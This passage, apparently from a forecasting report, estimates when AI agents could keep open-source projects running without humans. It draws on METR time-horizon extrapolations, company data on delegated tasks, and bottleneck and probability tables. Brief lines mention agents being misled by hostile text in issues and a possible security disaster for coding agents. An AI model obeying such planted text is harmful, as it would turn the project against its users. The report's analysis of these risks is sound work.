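METR also tested two kinds of judgement, with weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them:

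- Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models reached a grade of "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar must be lower than usefulness.
- Models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tasks in its test of Opus 5.5.

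A likely reason for the difference is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

Designing an evaluation that researchers will want to use is somewhat like choosing a feature that users will want, because the work can be competent and still useless. But both of METR's tasks come from AI research, and two tasks are too few to show a trend. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

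### Extrapolating from 27 hours

A 27-hour horizon has to double log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. The table starts from 20 November 2026 and uses two doubling times. The shorter is METR's recent figure, and the longer is from its original trend for models released from 2019 to 2025.

| Task length | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
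|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one working month) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 6.2 | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 7.8 | March 2029 | Mid-2031 |

At the faster rate, models would go from one-year tasks to three-year tasks in less than six months. This follows from steady doubling, but it is hard to picture what a model would have learned in those months.

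These dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon stays at about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would take another 3.3 doublings to reach the same length. The 80% horizon would then reach three-year tasks in March 2030 at the faster rate and spring 2033 at the slower one.

### How much the dates could move

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may be based on one or two people or on a guess. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them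 by 28 to 47%.

Applied to the October 2028 date for one-year tasks, changes of this size matter less than the choice between the two doubling times:

| Change | Effect on October 2028 |
|---|---|
| Present horizon 2.3 times higher or lower | About 4 months earlier or later |
| Failed human attempts counted | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| Doubling time 10% shorter or longer | About 2 months earlier or later |
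| Doubling time of 7 months | 21 months later |

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the trend shows.

The reanalysis also relies on METR's choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. When METR updated the test in early 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A handful of tasks can also change a single model's result. Excluding the public tasks lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because it had scored high on a few machine-learning problems among them.

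Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. With no failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it predicted less success on long tasks.

Past data also doesn't settle how the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of growth to METR's earlier results. The models fit those results about equally well but produce very different forecasts. Growth might speed up, since an AI that could do anything a person can would have no upper limit on its time horizon. In one well-known forecasting model, according to the METR note, changing the assumed acceleration can move the predicted date of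 the first fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

Companies can also measure how often agents finish the work employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March.

Agents' success varies widely between kinds of work, which an average does not show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An employee can learn to delegate the checks and write the inference code themselves, but agents in charge of a project would have to do whatever work the project needed.

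Longer tasks still involved people more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) includes a September finding, reported by Fortune (2026), that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. It also says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Google DeepMind's figures are consistent with this. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of the company's code changes still involved a person steering or contributing, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure shows how far a leading AI company is from letting agents work alone on its own code. It doesn't measure how often agents would succeed alone, because people may step in when they don't have to.

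METR's formula allows a rough comparison between the OpenAI figure and the benchmark. Suppose the typical delegated task takes three hours and the slope is again 0.6. A success rate of 46% then implies a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. If the slope was the same in March, the rise from 23% to 46% implies that the horizon doubled about every three months. If the slope in March was 1, meaning that success fell more steeply as tasks got longer, the doubling time was about six months.

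OpenAI's agents therefore did much worse on real work than on the benchmark, but they weren't clearly improving more slowly on it. If time horizons on real work stay one-twelfth as long as on the benchmark, the extrapolated dates move about 13 months later at the faster rate and 25 months later at the slower one.

### Naam's critique and the replies

The writer and investor Ramez Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same companies' data. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Real-work horizons were about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, as Faisal reports. Naam estimated benchmark horizons for the same models from their scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. His estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as their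 real-work horizons.

An agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes can still complete nearly half of three-hour tasks. For example, a success curve with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes. So Naam's low figures mostly reflect how unreliable agents are, even on short tasks.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. This matters more than the size of the gap. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's recent rate agents would reach each milestone on real work about 18 months later. If the gap keeps growing, METR's trend can't be used to predict when they will reach those milestones. Agents may also be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 50% horizon could then grow quickly while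 the 80% horizon lagged, and that progress would be less useful for a project that nobody is checking.

One of the three objections in Naam's post is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. The ratios do depend on converting ECI, an index of other benchmarks, into hours, but only an enormous conversion error could explain a 33-fold gap.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so outsiders can't easily check this. Faster progress at one company would bring the dates forward, but it wouldn't show that benchmarks predict real work.

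The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.8/0.9). With a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon by about two-thirds and the 50% horizon by about 30%. Impossible requests could therefore explain part of the gap, but a tenfold difference would remain.

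People may also delegate harder tasks as models improve. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers' agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If two-hour tasks in October were harder than two-hour tasks in June, the success rate could have stayed flat even as agents improved. This is a good reason to doubt that agents are improving as slowly as Naam's comparison suggests, though it doesn't make them more reliable at the work people now give them.

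These objections are weaker when the question is whether agents can sustain a project without people than when it is how capable models are. A project's users also make impossible requests, and they will probably ask for more as agents improve. Agents would have to recognise and decline the impossible ones, so OpenAI's delegated tasks resemble a maintainer's work more closely than METR's carefully specified tasks do.

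### Why a project isn't one long task

METR's tasks are single pieces of work that can't easily be split, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals another problem. By that definition, solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. For the same reason, METR wouldn't count three years of maintenance as a three-year task.

Most maintenance is closer to the 1,000 separate problems. The date library needs a leap-year fix this week and a dependency update next week, and an agent can do the second without remembering much about the first. So agents don't need a 6,000-hour horizon to keep a project going for 6,000 hours. A horizon of a few days could be enough for most individual jobs, and public models already reach that at 50% success on METR's tests.

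Agents can also try again, unless one failure ends the whole task, but attempts at the same task aren't independent. If they were, three attempts with a 50% success rate each would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5³). On tasks of about two hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, three attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 62.5%. No number of attempts would raise it above 67%, so switching to a newer model would help more than a fourth attempt.

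Retrying also requires the agent to know that it failed. METR's researchers use a program to check which attempts passed, but a project has no such grader for most of its work, and Cuadron and Gupta found that agents are unreliable reviewers. Some mistakes will therefore stay in the code while later tasks build on it.

Suppose agents finish 60 tasks a month and 3% of those tasks leave an unnoticed fault, which adds 1.8 faults a month. If users or later checks reveal each fault after two months on average, and the agents then fix it, the project has about 3.6 such faults at any time. If nobody ever finds the faults, agents with the same time horizon leave the project with about 65 after three years.

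Some of a project's work does consist of long tasks, such as replacing an outdated storage system that every other part of the program uses. The extrapolation to 167 hours is directly relevant to a change that would take one person a month, with the delay for real work added. But METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human tasks involve other people. The METR note asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the job completely alone. A project without humans requires the second, but the measure can't distinguish between the two because METR has no tasks with repeated human feedback.

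Time horizons are least informative about decisions whose effects take longest to appear. If the agents drop support for an old version of Python in month 4, large users might put off upgrading and finally switch to another library in month 20, even if every task in between passed its tests.

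## A forecast for each bottleneck

Time horizons cover only part of what a project needs, so this forecast considers code upkeep, review, incoming work, trust and standing separately before combining them. The dates and probabilities are this report's own estimates unless otherwise cited. They rest on judgement as much as data, and some are not based on any measurement.

### When each bottleneck might ease

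A bottleneck counts as relaxed here once its risk of ending the project is about 0.4% a month or less. With five independent bottlenecks at 0.4% each, a project has a roughly even chance of lasting three years.

The table applies this to a popular application, such as a photo editor or a chat program. The third column converts the 0.4% into something measurable, which takes some guesswork.

| Bottleneck | Best current measurement | Level that counts as relaxed | Trend | Median date (80% range) | Main reason it could be wrong |
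|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code upkeep | Claude Opus 5.5 makes a mistake on about 2.9% of clearly described changes | 0.5%, including on vaguely described changes | Halved in four months on clear requests, almost flat on vague ones | Mid-2028 (mid-2027 to 2033) | Debt may slow agents only after hundreds of changes |
| Review | Models judged finished solutions correctly 53% of the time | Stops 90% of bad changes and passes 90% of good ones | Nobody has repeated the measurement | Late 2028 (late 2027 to 2034) | Models may keep sharing the same blind spots |
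| Incoming work | Open issues at Vercel's AI SDK fell 17% in about six weeks, with a person approving merges | Stable backlog for a year without approval, and security fixes as fast as in human-run projects | One project, one period | Late 2028 (late 2027 to 2035) | Attackers' agents improve too |
| Trust | None; nobody seems to have asked users | At most 20% of users leave each year after learning that no person is in charge | None | Late 2029 (2027 to after 2040) | Users may not care, or one scandal may put them off for years |
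| Standing | None; a guess of 10% a year for an event that only the owner can handle | Below 5% a year | None; rules change in steps | Mid-2029 (2027 to 2038) | A host or regulator could settle it in either direction |

The forecast for code upkeep is mid-2028. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the chance of a mistake per request in BOBA-Bench halved in about 3.6 months. At that rate, it would fall from 2.9% to 0.5% by about June 2027. But this trend rests on only two models, and the top score on SlopCodeBench has barely moved. Time horizons on real work also trail the benchmarks by about a year, so the forecast adds a year.

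Better review can partly make up for worse upkeep, and vice versa, because a mistake reaches users only if the author makes it and the reviewer misses it. If 2.9% of changes contain a mistake and the reviewer misses 77% of those, about 2.2% of changes go out with a fault. That is about seven faults in 330 changes, or roughly three years of work at an ordinary pace. At the levels in the table, the rate is 0.05%, which means about a one in six chance of a single fault over the same 330 changes. Review gets a later date than upkeep because it also includes deciding what the project should become, and nobody has measured whether agents are improving at that.

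Agents could probably already keep a backlog stable if closing issues were all that counted. The forecast for incoming work is late 2028 because agents must also fix vulnerabilities correctly under a deadline and resist text that strangers write to mislead them, both of which are harder.

Better models directly ease the bottlenecks in upkeep, review and most incoming work. Trust and standing depend on users, hosting sites, insurers, regulators and courts. Capable agents help with these only indirectly, by building a good record, which takes time no matter how capable they are. The forecast ranges for trust and standing are therefore wider. They also start earlier than their medians might suggest, because many users would never notice the handover and a careful owner can already arrange most accounts and payments in advance.

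### Combining the five

Suppose a project has an 80% chance of getting past each of the five bottlenecks. If the bottlenecks are independent, its chance of getting past all of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The five risks probably aren't independent. A model that writes poor code is likely to review it poorly too, and a sponsor who stops paying ends the whole project. Suppose half of each 20% risk comes from one shared cause. That cause then has a 10% chance of ending the project. If it doesn't, the chance of getting past each bottleneck is 0.8/0.9, or 89%. The chance of getting past all five is therefore 0.9 × 0.89⁵, or about 50%. If the project always got past either all five or none, the chance would be 80%.

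Some links between the bottlenecks work in the other direction. Locking the release checks against agents, for example, helps trust but harms upkeep.

The list of five is also incomplete, because competition or obsolescence can end a project even if its agents do everything right. If the project also has an 80% chance of remaining wanted, the combined chance falls from 33% to 26% in the independent case and from 50% to 40% with the shared cause. Any other condition missing from the list would lower it further. Forecasts built from a list of conditions tend to overlook both shared causes and missing conditions, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

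### Three kinds of project

The next table gives the estimated chance that each bottleneck would *not* end a project within three years of agents taking it over in December 2026. The estimates are for a project whose owner has set aside money and whose harness switches to newer models as they appear, so much of the technical risk falls in the first year.

The small stable library resembles the date library. It gets a few issues a month, and its purpose rarely changes. The security infrastructure might be a library that encrypts web traffic, which thousands of other programs rely on to keep attackers out.

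| | Small stable library | Popular application | Security infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code upkeep | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Review | 80% | 55% | 45% |
| Incoming work | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| Trust | 90% | 70% | 25% |
| Standing | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Remaining wanted | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| All six, if independent | 37% | 6% | Under 1% |
| All six, with a shared cause | 46% | 12% | 2% |
| Able: median (80% range) | Mid-2027 (already able to 2031) | Mid-2030 (2028 to 2039) | 2033 (2029 to after 2045) |
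| Shown: median (80% range) | 2031 (2030 to 2037) | 2034 (2032 to after 2045) | 2039 (2033 to after 2050) |

In the row with a shared cause, that cause is assumed to account for half of the smallest of the five risks. For the small library, the smallest risk is 10%, so the shared cause accounts for 5 percentage points of it.

Agents are already close to sustaining a small, stable library, mainly because it needs so little work. The largest remaining risks are that a host suspends an account, an issue misleads the agent, or the harness stops without anyone noticing. All three could happen even if the library needs only ten changes a year.

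The popular application needs progress on all five bottlenecks. If agents became perfect at upkeep, review and incoming work tomorrow, its chance of being sustained without humans would still be only 39% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8). If instead only trust and standing were resolved, the chance would be 13%. The forecast date for agents being able to sustain the project, mid-2030, is a little after the last median in the table of bottlenecks because progress on any one of the five could be late.

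Agents are least likely to sustain security infrastructure without humans, even though its users need it most. A single mistake can expose millions of people, attackers have the strongest reasons to target it, and the companies that depend on it are the most likely to check who maintains it. Even if the agents' technical work were perfect, their chance of success would be just under 10%.

The dates for "shown" add more than three years, because someone also has to start a trial and the first one may fail. This delay should be short for small libraries, because many owners have lost interest in theirs, little is at stake, and several trials could start in the same month. The owner of a popular application has more to lose, and a company that depends on security software would almost certainly keep an engineer on call. One intervention by that engineer would end the human-free period, so agents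 could do almost all the maintenance for a decade without anyone completing a strict trial. There is perhaps a one in four chance that nobody will have completed one for security infrastructure by 2050.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

None of the published forecasts below covers the three-year question, but they show how far off informed people's predictions about coding agents can be, and in which direction.

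In early January 2026, Simon Willison predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI assistance. He expected conformance suites, large public sets of tests that any browser should pass, to make this much easier. Within weeks, Cursor published the browser its agents had written, and Willison concluded in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that his prediction might have been off by three years. When Cursor announced the project, its CI was failing and the repository had no build instructions. After Cursor added some, the browser ran, but with a garbled tab name, unstyled buttons and an oversized plus icon on Google's home page.

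Later that month, one engineer directing a single agent produced a basic browser in three days and 20,000 lines of code. Willison then raised the 2029 prediction to a production-grade browser built by a small team with AI assistance. The first forecast was far too cautious about building a browser, but the new one still allows three years and a team of people to make one good enough to rely on.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed over 100 hours instead.

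In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, much closer to the January forecast than to the correction. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the result doesn't show which forecast was better. Cotra had also warned that METR might be unable to build tasks long enough to measure the true horizon. Still, an expert changed a forecast by a factor of four in seven weeks because of one surprising model, which is a good reason to forecast wide ranges.

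The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, publishes the most detailed record. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Meanwhile, their forecasts moved earlier. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

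In August 2026, the AI Futures Project based its forecasts partly on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The project's model gave a 70% chance of reaching that milestone by January 2030. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, lowered this to 60% to allow for unknown errors. Eli Lifland made a similar adjustment, and noted that an earlier one had improved the forecast. In that case, the model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, and Lifland had chosen 2030 instead.

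Three months later, the same group reversed course and sharply shortened its timelines. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4%. They all now expect that 2027 will bring an AI that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff, and they put the chance that AI can automate all office work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

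If Lifland and colleagues are right, the three technical bottlenecks could be gone by early 2028. The estimates here are more cautious, with about a 30% chance that the code upkeep bottleneck is relaxed by the end of 2027. One reason is that Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, while the dates here allow for one. Another is that their update depends heavily on METR's report, from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

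OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is in the same period. By its own measurements, it met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern" on schedule, in September 2026. The automated researcher is meant to work under human supervision, so meeting the target wouldn't show that agents can work unsupervised.

Adam Leventhal predicted a crisis of "AI slop" in open source within three years on *Predictions 2026!!*, an episode of the podcast Oxide and Friends. Such a crisis could push projects towards agents, since no person could read all the submissions. It could also make users more suspicious of any project without people.

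These forecasters have predicted capabilities both too early and too late, by up to three years. No one has a track record of forecasting trust or standing.

### Reasons to expect earlier dates

Progress could speed up further if AI systems help to build better ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Even doubling the pace would have a limited effect on the forecast for code upkeep. The nine months of extrapolation behind the mid-2028 date would shrink to four or five, and the gap between benchmarks and real work might also close sooner. Trust and standing wouldn't grow proportionally faster, so the date for the popular application would move up by perhaps a year.

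Agents might also need less ability than the table assumes. In the March post, Cotra suggests that most large software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If this were completely true, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could sustain a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. At its recent growth rate, METR's 80% horizon would reach 80 hours in about May 2028, which fits the median for upkeep. Cotra doubts it is completely true, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap enough to run, and patient enough, to keep far more detailed records than people do.

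Cheap labour also allows redundancy. Three models from different companies could each write the same change, and a program could run all three versions on the same inputs and choose one whose results match another's. If each model makes a mistake 2.9% of the time and the mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong only 0.25% of the time, which is better than the 0.5% in the table. If 30% of each model's mistakes are ones that all three make, the rate is about 1%, which is still about two thirds lower than a single model's. In the earlier three-year budget for a mid-sized project, tripling the cost of code changes would raise the total from about $62,000 to about $139,000 at constant prices.

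This works only for requests with one right answer. Three models can agree on whether the date library should read "03/04" as March or April, and half the users may still want the other reading. Money alone evidently doesn't remove the need for people either. Udinmwen reports that top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, more than that mid-sized project's budget for a year, and that OpenAI's people still set the priorities.

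### Rebuilding instead of maintaining

Agents could avoid some upkeep by replacing old code before it becomes unmanageable. They would keep the last good version as a reference, collect its tests and examples of real use, and write a new version from scratch. A program would run both versions on the same inputs and report every difference, and the agents would publish the new version once they had explained or removed each one.

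Rebuilding turns vague maintenance into the kind of work agents do best. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, agents will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy and cheap to check and the tasks need few new ideas. The existing program makes a rebuild easy to check, as conformance suites do for browsers. Cost is no obstacle for smaller programs, since Genesis built its C compiler for $44 in model charges. If agents rebuilt a library every 18 months, they would never work with ten years of accumulated shortcuts.

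The weakness of rebuilding is that it can change behaviour that no test covers. Suppose users rely on 2,000 behaviours of a library and its tests cover 99% of them, leaving 20 untested. If a rebuild changes 30% of those, six break at once. Two rebuilds in three years would break 12, slightly more than the ten or so mistakes expected from ordinary changes over the same period. Users can also work around one broken behaviour more easily than six in the same release. So although rebuilding clears technical debt, it doesn't clearly reduce the number of faults that users see.

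Whether to rebuild depends on the project. A small library with a precise purpose is a good candidate, because its tests can cover nearly everything it does. Rebuilding a popular application may break uses that nobody recorded, such as opening a designer's ten-year-old file. Security software is the riskiest to rebuild, because old code often contains odd-looking lines that block a particular attack, and a new version may omit them if no test checks for that attack. A sensible compromise would be to rebuild one part at a time and keep the old part available so users can switch back.

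Rebuilding also complicates the forecast. If any company can have its own agents rebuild a library in an afternoon, companies may stop using the public version. The project would then fail because it had lost its users, even though they would all still have working software.

### Reasons to expect later dates

Models learn slowly from decisions whose effects appear late, such as dropping support for an old version of Python. Companies could train models on the histories of old projects instead, but a history doesn't show what would have happened if people had decided differently. Models may therefore keep getting better at writing code while improving only slowly at deciding a project's direction.

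Rare disasters are hard to rule out for a similar reason. A popular application that publishes a release every week makes 156 in three years. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one release in 1,000 is disastrous, one would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster, which is three years of releases from 19 such projects. METR expects time horizons at 99% reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, though it can't measure them. Redwood Research expects a much larger gap between reliability levels for now, with 90% horizons of only hours or days even where the 50% horizon is years. Such an agent could rebuild an application but still fail one in ten routine tasks that take a day.

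A disaster in one agent-run project would also hurt the others. *Link* (2026), a blog post that lists Willison's predictions for 2026, includes a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents, named after the space shuttle lost in 1986. After such an event, hosting sites might require a person to approve releases, and companies might ban software that no person reviews. Either decision could set back trust and standing for every agent-run project within weeks, however good its record.

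Naam's figures give another reason to forecast later dates. His ratio of 33 between benchmark and real-work horizons compares estimates for the same OpenAI models. He finds a ratio of 133 when he compares against his estimate for the best model available on 1 September 2026. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the larger gap would take about 25 months to close, and the smaller one 18. The larger ratio is probably too pessimistic, because it partly reflects differences between companies' models. If it were right, the median for code upkeep would move to about mid-2029.

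The law could delay the dates even if agents do everything well. The first companies to test how the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to an agent-run project will have no precedent. Most would probably keep a person responsible for releases until a regulator or court clarified what the law requires. Governments or AI companies could also slow the development of the models, as Lifland and colleagues urge them to. A two-year pause would delay the technical dates by up to two years, but hosts, insurers and regulators could use that time to settle the rules for projects that no person runs.
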